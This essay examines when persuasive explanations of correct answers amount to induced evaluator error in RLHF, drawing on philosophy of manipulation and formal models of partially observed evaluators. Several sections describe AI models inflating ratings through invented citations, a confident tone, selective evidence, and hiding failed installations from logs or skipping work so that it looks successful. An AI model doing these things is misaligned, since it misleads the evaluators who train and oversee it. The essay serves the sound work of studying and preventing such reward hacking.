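# Do Clear, Persuasive Explanations of Correct Answers Count as Induced Evaluator Error?

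## The question, and the two kinds of evaluator error

Developers train and test AI models partly on the verdicts of evaluators, the people or models that judge the answers. An answer usually comes with an explanation, which affects the verdict. Induced evaluator error occurs when a model's output moves the verdict away from the one the evaluator would have reached with full information. Clear, persuasive explanations of correct answers also move verdicts, but it isn't obvious whether they count as induced evaluator error.

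Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a theorem. The evaluator, a competent mathematician with twenty minutes to check it, gets stuck at the fourth line, where the proof relies on a lemma without naming it, and marks the proof wrong. The model then writes a second version that makes the same argument but names the lemma, shows that its conditions hold and splits the long step in two. The evaluator follows this version to the end and accepts it. Both versions were correct, and the rating rose only because the presentation changed. Did the model manipulate the evaluator?

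A real case of the first half of this story comes from mathematics. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a scholar with no university post, published a solution to Gauss's class number 1 problem. As Patterson recounts in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, mathematicians did not accept the proof at the time. Others went back to the same paper and found it sound only after Harold Stark and Alan Baker had solved the problem in 1966, by which time readers knew more.

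### The standard and the four outcomes

An evaluator's verdict is wrong if it differs from their full-information judgment, which is the verdict they would give with all the relevant facts and the time and skill to use them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay urging social scientists to study the people whose judgments train AI, presents the idea as a thought experiment. Suppose a person has access to all the knowledge in the world, can think for as long as they like, and has their biases pointed out in a way that helps them avoid those biases. The answer they would then give is the one to aim for. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

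The essay also lists reasons why the answer a person gives today may fall short. The person may be biased, or may lack knowledge the question requires. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice can depend on both medicine and law. The question may also need more computation than anyone can do in the time available. The essay expresses doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual human beings, and people dispute what the standard means when values are involved. This is a small problem for proofs, because with enough time and skill the mathematician would accept a valid proof and reject an invalid one. So "correct" can stand for "what the evaluator would approve with full information".

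That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Wrong answer | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of automatic checkers' errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call false acceptances "false positives" and false rejections "false negatives".

In the opening case, the full-information judgment was "accept" all along, so the first verdict was a false rejection and the second version of the proof corrected it. If any output induced an error, it was the first version, whose unexplained fourth line led a competent reader to reject a valid proof. Induced error can be a wrong rejection as well as a wrong approval, which is easy to miss because the word "manipulation" suggests a push towards approval. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024)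 builds a formal model on a similar idea, in which behaviour misleads when it makes the evaluator's estimate of the outcome less accurate and informs when it makes the estimate more accurate.

### How a rating becomes a training target

A single wrong verdict matters little. Verdicts matter because developers train on them, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps:

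1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect evaluators' preferences, typically by showing two answers to the same question and asking which is better. On these choices they train a reward model, a second model that predicts the evaluators' ratings.
3. The language model, now in the role of the policy, writes a great many answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

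The usual reward model is a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score r. The probability that the evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds, and if A leads by one point, the evaluator prefers it about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for correctness, and the scores come from the choices evaluators made, whatever their reasons. Some developers use AI judges instead of people, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that the reward then takes on the judging model's blind spots.

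When the two proofs are compared in this process, the clearer one wins. Training then pushes the reward model to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the winner from the other proof. The winner names its lemma and checks the conditions, but it is also longer, has more line breaks and probably sounds more confident. One comparison cannot show which of these features made the evaluator prefer it. Thousands of comparisons can narrow down the possibilities, but only to the features that influence evaluators, whether for good reasons or bad.

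Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. The first is correctness, which takes several experts without a time limit to establish. The second is the rating that an individual gives under time pressure. The third is the training reward, an automatic imitation of such ratings that developers use because people are too slow and expensive to rate outputs during training. Training directly optimizes only this reward. If hurried evaluators give higher ratings to an assured tone, a reward model that imitates them well will score it highly too.

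### Why one kind of error grows under training

Many evaluator mistakes have nothing to do with the policy, as when the mathematician is tired and ticks the wrong box. Such mistakes are exogenous noise, and training still works fairly well despite them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, strictly define random error as error whose probability, given whether the answer is correct, does not depend on the question or on anything else about the answer.

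Gupta and Joshi give the arithmetic. Let ρ⁺ be the rate of false acceptance and ρ⁻ the rate of false rejection, and let an accepted answer earn a reward of 1. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, at random. Wrong answers then earn an expected reward of 0.1 and correct answers earn 0.8, so the gap, J, is 0.7. The gap would be 1 without noise, so the signal is weaker, but correct answers still earn more. Wording doesn't affect these error rates, so the policy can raise its expected reward only by being right more often. This kind of noise does slow learning, and if it brings J down to zero, the policy has nothing to learn from.

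Induced error removes the assumption that makes this work, because the chance of a wrong verdict now depends on what the policy writes. The policy can therefore also score highly by writing things that cause false acceptances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a simple example from the early days of RLHF, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball, which earns the same score as grasping it if the evaluator cannot tell the difference.

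None of this requires the policy to intend anything or to represent the evaluator's weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an error that is rare at first can become common just because training keeps the outputs that score well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes misleading answers from deliberate deception, because a system trained on human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

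*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the growth in a small worked example. A policy can choose among three answers to a question. Each answer has a true acceptability and a spurious score for something that shouldn't count, which could be a slick manner. The reward is 0.6 times the true acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

| Answer | Share before training | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
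|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, this reward looks reasonable. It ranks answer 1 well above answer 2, and the one answer it gets badly wrong, answer 3, makes up only 2% of the output. Average acceptability is 0.743. Training then multiplies each answer's share by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the shares to sum to one, where a smaller λ means harder optimization. At λ = 0.05, average acceptability rises to about 0.86, because most of the weight on answer 2 has moved to answer 1. At λ = 0.01, answer 3 has grown to 23% of the output and acceptability has fallen back to 0.78. At λ = 0.005, answer 3 makes up 69% and acceptability is 0.55, well below where it started. The average reward rises at every step. Lambert uses the term over-optimization for this pattern, in which a proxy keeps rising while the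 real goal improves and then declines.

If the spurious part had been exogenous noise, it would have added the same amount on average to all three answers, and answer 1 would have won no matter how strong the optimization was.

Growth is not automatic, though, because training can only reinforce what the policy produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that wrong rewards barely matter when they fall on outputs that are improbable enough at the start. The initial probability their bound allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training. This result offers limited reassurance about persuasive writing, because a confident tone and a tidy layout are common in the human text that language models learn from, and a policy presumably produces both from the start of training.

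The same process also reduces false rejections. A policy that loses reward whenever it skips a lemma will learn to skip fewer lemmas. So training on ratings pushes the policy to remove the evaluator errors that obscure writing causes and to find the ones that slick writing causes, and both changes show up as higher ratings.

### Two opposite mistakes

A change that raises a rating without changing the answer isn't necessarily manipulation. A verdict ought to depend on the answer, but an evaluator can't see directly whether a proof is valid and has to judge it from the text. The terse first version of the proof was also a presentation, and a bad one, so the verdict on it isn't a neutral baseline. The poor presentation interfered with that verdict, and a clearer one can correct it.

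A statement made in support of a correct answer can still do harm. Suppose the first version of the proof, with its fourth line unchanged, now opens with the sentence, "Three specialists in this field have checked this argument." No specialist has seen it, but the sentence reassures the evaluator, who accepts the proof. Because the proof is valid, the verdict agrees with the full-information judgment and is not a false acceptance. But the evaluator understands the proof no better than before, and the reward has reinforced a sentence that could just as easily introduce an invalid proof. Training on that reward makes the sentence more common in all answers, including incorrect ones, where it leads to false acceptances.

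Made-up figures show how little we can tell from the rating about which of these is happening. An evaluator judges 100 answers, 60 of them correct, in each of three styles.

| Style | Correct answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Total accepted | Verdicts that match full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Clearer | 55 | 10 | 65 | 85 |
| Slicker | 45 | 20 | 65 | 65 |

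Both changes of style raise approval from 50 to 65, but one increases the evaluator's correct verdicts by fifteen and the other reduces them by five. A developer who sees only the approval totals would have no reason to prefer either.

Developers still have to set a policy on presentation. One option is to penalize whatever makes answers more persuasive. AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic benchmarks for chat models, already adjust their scores for length because models had been winning by being wordy. That adjustment is sensible for a benchmark, but a general training penalty on persuasiveness would lower the second proof's reward for the lines that made it checkable, and push the model back towards proofs like the first. Correct answers would then lose reward to false rejections. Lambert argues more broadly that style and information are hard to separate, and that critics who dismissed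 RLHF as mere style transfer underrated what it does.

It has become easier to see what is lost without clear explanations. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and there was no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians struggling to learn anything from it. A machine could confirm that this proof was correct without any explanation, but most questions that people put to AI models have no such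 checker, and a reader who cannot follow the answer has no good way to judge it.

Now suppose the developer instead rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Some of the gain will be real, as with the second proof. Some may come from answers that are longer and more confident but no more useful, which Lambert gives as a typical product of over-optimization. With strong enough optimization, the policy can end up like the one in the worked example, giving mostly answers that score well but deserve to fail. The developer would not see this in the approval figures, which keep rising while the evaluators' verdicts get worse.

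## Three tests for telling explanation from manipulation

A developer cannot tell from approval totals whether an answer is clearer or merely slicker, and so needs another test. Three tests look reasonable, but they give different results even for ordinary answers.

- Result test: an explanation passes if it moved the verdict towards the full-information judgment.
- Route test: it passes if the evaluator, once fully informed, would still endorse what moved them.
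- Technique test: it passes if the feature that won acceptance would have won less of it for a wrong answer.

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes something close to the result test. It calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests a practical check similar to the route test, which is to ask people whether they approve of a change in themselves after a system has caused it. The technique test applies to a way of explaining rather than to a single verdict. All three tests have numerical versions, but pass or fail is enough to show where they disagree.

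The result test needs a baseline against which to measure any change in the evaluator's verdict. Carroll and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in defining harm. If the baseline is the person's earlier state, every change counts as damage, including what they learned from reading the news. In the cases below, the baseline is the verdict the evaluator would have given on the answer without an explanation.

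### Five answers

Suppose someone asks a model how many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each final zero needs a factor of 10, which means a 2 and a 5. The product has more 2s than 5s, so it is enough to count the 5s. The twenty multiples of 5 supply one each, and 25, 50, 75 and 100 supply a second, which makes 24. The evaluator has a minute to judge the answer and would reject a number without an explanation.

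The model might answer 24 and set out this count, which the evaluator checks line by line and accepts. The verdict is now right, and the evaluator would still rely on the count after learning all of mathematics. To reach 25 in the same layout, the model would have to write a false line, which the evaluator might catch. The answer therefore passes all three tests.

Now suppose the model answers 24 and cites a table in a handbook that does not exist. The evaluator trusts handbooks and accepts the answer. The verdict is correct, so the answer passes the result test. It fails the route test, because nobody who knew the handbook was fictional would endorse relying on it. It also fails the technique test, because a fictional handbook could just as easily support 25. Even the result test is passed only for the evaluator's belief about 100!, since the evaluator now also believes that the handbook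 exists. A developer who collects verdicts only on the answer will not detect that false belief.

A confident tone is harder to classify. The model correctly answers 24 and adds that there is no doubt about it, and the evaluator accepts. Whether the evaluator would endorse being persuaded this way depends on the model's record. If the model sounds certain only when it is nearly always right, its tone is evidence that the evaluator can reasonably rely on, but if it sounds certain about everything, the tone is worthless. Either way, the answer fails the technique test, because the same sentence would sound just as convincing with 25 in it.

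The tests also conflict on an honest mistake. The model answers 20, reasoning that a zero needs a 5, that there are twenty multiples of 5 up to 100, and that each supplies one. The reasoning is open and easy to follow, but it misses the second 5 in 25, 50, 75 and 100. The evaluator misses it too and accepts the answer. This is a false acceptance, so the explanation fails the result test. It also fails the route test, at least on a strict reading, because a false step persuaded the evaluator, who would reject that step on learning more. On a looser reading, they might still endorse their general habit of trusting arguments they have checked. But the clear layout passes the technique test, because it helps correct answers more than wrong ones by showing readers exactly where to look for a mistake. If the evaluator had checked 25, the same layout would have led them to correctly reject the answer.

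The last case involves a contested question. A resident asks whether the town should close its main street to cars. The model recommends closing it and accurately describes four real studies in which shops or air quality did well after a closure, but it omits three equally good studies that found the opposite. The result test may give no answer here, because it isn't clear what the resident would conclude with full information, or whether they would reach any single conclusion. The route test is easier to apply. Most people who learned of the missing studies would object to having decided without them, although someone who had asked only for the case in favour would not. The technique test needs a small change because neither answer is plainly wrong. We can ask whether the same method would have supported the opposite recommendation, and it would have, using the other three studies.

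| Answer | Result test | Route test | Technique test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with checkable steps | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correct, with an invented citation | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct, in a confident tone | Pass | Depends on the model's record | Fail |
| Wrong, with honest, clear reasoning | Fail | Fail on a strict reading | Pass |
| True but selected evidence on a contested matter | Often no answer | Usually fail | Fail |

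Induced evaluator error and manipulation can each occur without the other. The invented citation looks like manipulation, even though the verdict on the answer is right. The honest mistake causes a real evaluator error, but it would be odd to say that the model manipulated anyone.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between coercion and rational persuasion. One popular idea is that it bypasses reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) relies on this idea when it says that deception causes "process harm" because deception always circumvents a person's rational decision-making.

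"Bypass" is hard to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) considers a strict reading and a loose one. The strict reading covers things like hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, but leaves out guilt trips and most other everyday manipulation. If any non-rational influence counts, as on the loose reading, then so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Requiring the influence to be hidden doesn't solve the problem either, because a teenager who nags for a phone is being manipulative but hides nothing. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* also argues that manipulation is sometimes overt.

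The invented citation shows the weakness of the strict reading. The evaluator reasons correctly from a false premise that the model supplied: handbooks are usually right about factorials, this handbook gives 24, so the answer is probably 24.

Robert Noggle's account fits this case better. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he describes manipulation as leading someone astray through belief, desire or emotion, which he calls "levers". Each has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Acting manipulatively means trying to make someone fall short of these ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this with other "trickery" accounts, on which the manipulator tricks the target into a faulty mental state.

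Selected evidence is wrong because it violates the ideal of relevance. A charity appeal that omits how much of the money goes on salaries is manipulative for Noggle, even if every sentence in it is true. So are Iago's red herrings in *Othello*. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent crashes to keep you off a plane. Every explanation leaves things out, including the good count of the 5s, which never proves that there are enough 2s. An omission matters if the omitted part would have made a difference to the reader. Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant, which is one reason selected evidence on a contested matter is so hard to judge.

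Several philosophers also deny that manipulation must leave its target worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. This may be justified on balance, but it still seems the friend should have used an honest method if one was available. The entry also reports Massimo Renzo's view that a manipulator can get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. That describes the evaluator who accepts 24 because of a fictional handbook. If Renzo is right, an explanation can pass the result test and still be manipulative, and the route test is closer to what "manipulation" means.

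The route test also explains why clear steps are not manipulative, even though the model uses them to change someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues consider a proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. They object that a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more would then count as manipulative. Such a system is useful because it changes what students believe.

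### Whether intent matters

Noggle defines manipulation by intent. An act is manipulative if the influencer means to move someone away from what the influencer considers the ideal. He compares this to lying, since a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat says something false but doesn't lie. He also argues that without the intent requirement, people could manipulate without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid people to do what they can't tell they are doing.

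As we would expect, the honest mistake about 100! is not manipulative on this view, since the model was not trying to mislead. But the view has the awkward implication that if a language model has no beliefs or intentions, nothing it writes is manipulative, not even the invented citation.

Carroll and colleagues try to define intent without settling what goes on in a model's mind. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Intent is one of four things they think a definition of manipulation might include, along with incentives (whether the behaviour raises reward in training), covertness and harm.

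Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. Suppose a system that is trying actions more or less at random does something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward. If intent isn't required, this counts as manipulation, although it looks like an accident. But requiring intent means somebody has to measure it, and researchers don't agree on how to do that or on how much intent is enough. One approach they review is to check whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. In our case, we would check whether the model stops inventing handbooks once evaluators stop being impressed by them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that financial regulators require market manipulation to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

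Other writers drop the requirement. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs that help bring about some outcome connected with the AI system's training. This would cover a model that regularly invents sources because evaluators reward them, but not a one-off slip. Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as a kind of indifferent influence, one not explained by an aim of revealing reasons. A typical case is someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to.

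Indifference describes training on approval well, because the reward is the same whether an answer won approval by giving good reasons or by sounding sure. But as a test for manipulation, it may be too broad. A policy trained this way may write out the count of the 5s only because evaluators like it, in which case even the clearest explanation in our set would count as manipulative. A developer needs to know whether the text reveals reasons, whatever process led the policy to write it.

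We can therefore set intent aside when identifying induced evaluator error. Noggle wanted a rule that people could apply to their own conduct, but a developer adjusting a reward doesn't need the policy to judge its own conduct. Intent matters for other questions, such as how the model will behave with a new kind of evaluator. A system that plans around its evaluators' weaknesses will presumably look for new ones, while a system that has only learned a habit may repeat it.

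### What each test would reward

Each test could guide a training signal, and each would teach a policy something different.

Under the result test, a developer rewards explanations that leave the evaluator with the right verdict, which is possible only where the developer already knows the right answer. Even there, the developer would fully reward an explanation that cites the invented handbook whenever the answer happens to be 24, and training would then spread the tactic to wrong answers. The same would happen with the three imaginary specialists who vouched for the proof. Developers still need the result test because it is the only one of the three tests that reliably catches the honest mistake.

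The route test would immediately remove the reward from the handbook. Applying it means going back to evaluators, telling them that the source was fictional or that three studies were missing, and finding out whether they stand by what persuaded them. This is slow, and it relies on people knowing what persuaded them, which they often don't. An evaluator swayed by a confident tone may sincerely report that the argument was convincing. Carroll and colleagues warn that people can be wrong about how a system influences them, and that merely asking whether it changed their behaviour can push them towards saying yes.

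The technique test doesn't require such self-knowledge. A developer can attach the same tone, layout or citation style to right and wrong answers and see which ones evaluators accept. The developer can then judge the feature before training makes it common.

The timing matters because training can make a confident tone unreliable. Suppose that before training, the model sounds certain only when it is very likely to be right, so evaluators do well to trust its tone. Training on their approval rewards sounding certain, even on answers the model gets wrong. The model learns to sound certain more often, and its tone stops being evidence that it is right. An explanation that passed the route test before training now fails it, even though the evaluators have done nothing differently. This may already have happened. Carroll and colleagues cite the observation that language models often seem authoritative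 when they are wrong, and suggest that this may be because authoritative language fooled the people who rated the answers.

Noggle argues against listing inherently manipulative influences, because the same technique can mislead in one setting and help in another. A vivid description of starving children can exploit someone's feelings or remind them of something that matters, depending on the direction in which the speaker means to move them. This is a reason to be suspicious of any test of techniques, and a good objection if the aim is to decide whether a person has behaved badly. It has less force against a training signal, because rewarding vivid descriptions rewards every one that evaluators like, whichever way it moves them. Unless something else in training determines the direction, the developer has to ask what the technique does when the answer is wrong.

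The technique test correctly passes the layout of the honest mistake, but it does not help find the mistake. It can also be too strict. If an evaluator is so suspicious that they reject many correct answers, a friendly tone that raises acceptance equally for right and wrong answers may correct more verdicts than it makes wrong. It is probably best to judge style by the technique test, check correctness separately, and keep the route test for things like invented sources and missing evidence, where it is easy to say what the evaluator was not told.

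### Objections to the full-information standard

The result and route tests both rely on the idea of a fully informed evaluator. Philosophers have debated this idea for decades, mostly in connection with well-being. On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they knew all about the lives open to them. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable.

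A post that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong sets out his four objections. A person's informed self would change over time, so the person would have many informed selves giving conflicting advice. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can make a person a worse judge of another. To avoid this problem, the informed self might live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it, and the process might drive the person mad. Finally, an informed self used to a much better existence might decide that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead.

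Connie Rosati (1995) made two related objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that people may not care what their informed selves want. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would. The second is that the informed self may be impossible. It would have to appreciate fully both a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, and anyone able to do that might have no settled character left with which to prefer either. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks the second objection, that the informed self is incoherent, succeeds against the standard version of the view. Shemmer also notes that Rosati is unsure how far the first objection, about the informed self's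 authority, goes. Rosati allows that an informed self can have authority for us if it speaks to the concerns that made us want a better view.

The best replies require less of the ideal judge. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to a standard of knowing everything there is to know, but not to more modest standards, such as knowing all that the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by gwern and crazy88, argues that the weak point of Sobel's argument is its requirement that the judge never err. If the judge may sometimes be wrong, most of the difficulties lose their force. The post adds that a definition of value has to work in every case, whereas a method for finding out what someone values only has to be accurate enough. It suggests simulating several informed versions of a person and letting them vote and bargain, which deals with the conflicting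 advice but not obviously with the contempt for ordinary life.

None of this threatens the verdict on 100!. The evaluator's informed self would answer 24 whenever asked, and would not need to experience other lives to reach that answer. Authority is not a problem either, because an evaluator who learns that they would accept the answer after checking every step has an excellent reason to accept it now, whatever their tastes.

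David Enoch's argument, which Sobel (2009) sets out and answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the difference. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a fresh battery couldn't make it more accurate. Giving an evaluator more knowledge and time to judge a sum makes sense for the same reason as changing the battery. But if what is good for someone depends on what they would want, there is no separate fact for a better-informed wish to track, so it is unclear why that wish should count for more than their actual one. Sobel replies that information still has a purpose, because it shows people what their options would really be like. A careful ice cream taster rinses their mouth between flavours to taste each one properly, which makes sense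 even if there is no correct favourite to discover.

The question about the main street is partly about facts and partly about values. More evidence brings people closer to knowing whether shops lose customers after a closure. But two well-informed residents may disagree about how much a quiet street is worth compared with an easy drive to the chemist, and the same resident may answer differently at thirty and at seventy. There may be no single full-information judgment on that part, so the result test can't be used to tell whether the model's answer moved anyone the right way. For the route test, the resident needs to know only what the model left out. A developer can show them the three missing studies and ask whether they are still content with how they made up their mind.

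## What formal models of an under-informed evaluator say

The result test gives a pass or a fail, but training responds to amounts: how far an explanation moves a rating, and whatever else it costs. The formal model that Lang and colleagues built puts numbers on both. They had in mind agents whose work people see only in part, such as a software assistant that runs many commands and leaves a log. The model works like this:

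1. The agent acts, which produces a full history of events. The history has a true return, G, which measures how good it was by the evaluator's own values.
2. The evaluator sees only part of the history, such as the log. Different histories can leave the same log.
3. The evaluator has a belief about what lies behind each log, in the form of a probability for every history that could have produced it. The average of G under this belief is G_obs, which is how good the history looks.
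4. The evaluator compares pairs of logs and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs as the score.
5. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it recovers G_obs (up to a constant) and trains the policy to maximize it.

G corresponds to the full-information judgment, and G_obs to the rating the evaluator actually gives. The evaluator can form the belief in step 3 carefully or foolishly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which builds on the model, also finds that RLHF learns G_obs if nobody corrects for the evaluator's limited view.

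### Two errors and four ways to change them

The evaluator makes an overestimation error of max(0, G_obs − G) when a history looks better than it is, and an underestimation error of max(0, G − G_obs) when it looks worse. An agent's behaviour can increase or reduce either error, and Lang and colleagues name all four possibilities.

| | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that increases it (misleading) | Inflating | Downplaying |
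| Behaviour that reduces it (informing) | Disillusioning | Justifying |

In this scheme, a clear explanation of a correct answer, such as the second version of the proof, is justifying. Pointing out a flaw in the model's own attractive answer is disillusioning. It also informs the evaluator, but it lowers the rating.

An explanation can both justify an answer and inflate its rating. Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10, and an evaluator who sees it without an explanation gives it 5. An explanation that raises the rating to 7 corrects the underestimate. One that raises it to 8 makes the evaluator overestimate the answer, but the rating is still closer to the truth than 5 was. One that raises it to 9 replaces an underestimate of 2 with an overestimate of 2, so the evaluator is as far from the truth as before. The reward keeps rising from 5 to 9, so it doesn't show where the explanation stopped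 informing the evaluator.

Overestimates and underestimates have to be averaged separately because they can cancel out. If two answers both deserve a 7, and one gets a 9 and the other a 5, the average rating is still 7 even though both ratings are wrong.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the overestimation error is 1 for a false acceptance and the underestimation error is 1 for a false rejection. This gives a simple identity:

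answers accepted − answers correct = false acceptances − false rejections.

In the earlier example with 100 answers, the difference between the two kinds of error is 5 for both the clearer and the slicker style, although the slicker style causes ten more errors of each kind. Even a developer who knows exactly how many answers are correct can work out only this difference from the approval total, not the number of errors of each kind.

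### What happens when training maximizes appearances

Lang and colleagues define two ways training can go wrong, each by comparison with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more, on average, than they overestimate the reference policy, and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it less than they underestimate the reference policy, and its true return is lower. Overjustification means giving up too much return to inform the evaluator. Their example is a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and leave the rest for planning, but spends the whole hour on the details. The advisor ends up better informed about last week, and the project is worse off.

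Their main result, Theorem 4.5, is that if the trained policy is not truly the best one, and the best one does not maximize the average of G_obs, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. The theorem assumes that a given history always produces the same log, that evaluators choose as described above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy that maximizes the average of G_obs.

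The proof uses the fact that, for every history, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The same is therefore true of the averages. Going from the best policy to the trained one raises average G_obs and lowers average G, so the average of G_obs − G increases. That can happen only if average overestimation rises or average underestimation falls.

One of the paper's examples illustrates inflation. An agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. If the installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent ran the command in a form that suppresses error messages. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could therefore mean a hidden failure or no attempt. The evaluator scores a visible failure at −5 and a hidden one at −(5 + r), where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding. If the evaluator thinks a silent log means a hidden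 failure with probability p, silence lowers the rating by p(5 + r), so training rewards hiding failures whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, training would stop rewarding concealment only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure.

"Deceptive" does not imply intention here. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's mental processes and covers behaviour found by trial and error. He also said that they had considered allowing any reference policy but decided against it because a different choice changes the definition's meaning so much, and he believed that the theorem would then fail. The baseline problem from the result test therefore comes up again. Compared with the best policy, a trained policy may count as deceptive only because the best one happens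 to keep people unusually well informed, which Filan raised as an oddity of the definition.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors favour it over the best policy by at least the difference in their true returns. They call this gain a "deceptive advantage", but the inequality also holds when the gain comes from telling the evaluator the truth.

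### When the best policy leaves the evaluator mistaken

Another example from Lang and colleagues shows how telling the truth can be the problem. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The attempt succeeds half the time, gaining 5 points if it succeeds and losing 1 if it fails. The default log records failures but not successes, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also switch on verbose logging, which records success at length. The evaluator dislikes reading the long log, so a success recorded this way is worth only 4 points.

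On average, installing with default logging is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points. Verbose logging is worth 1.5, and skipping NumPy is worth 0. How good each option looks to the evaluator depends on how they interpret a silent log.

| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks if the evaluator thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Value as it looks if the evaluator thinks silence means success 90% of the time |
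|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With the suspicious evaluator, RLHF selects verbose logging. The evaluator then knows exactly what happened, so both errors are zero. But this policy is half a point worse for the evaluator than the best one, under which they would underestimate the agent by 2.25 points on average. If we judged policies only by how accurate they make the evaluator, we would choose the worse policy.

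With the trusting evaluator, RLHF selects skipping, because the evaluator credits the agent with an installation it never attempted. Skipping always looks better than default logging, which leaves the same log when the installation works and an error when it fails, so no belief about silent logs would lead RLHF to select default logging. For a similar example with three actions, Lang and colleagues prove that no consistent way of choosing between observations would lead training to the best action.

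In the trusting evaluator's case, Lang and colleagues classify skipping as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although an agent that skips the work hasn't informed the evaluator of anything. Skipping meets the definition of overjustification because underestimation falls from 0.25 to zero, but it falls only because there are no successful installations left to underestimate. A drop in underestimation across a whole policy is therefore weak evidence that its explanations improved, since the policy may have stopped giving the kind of answer that evaluators used to underrate.

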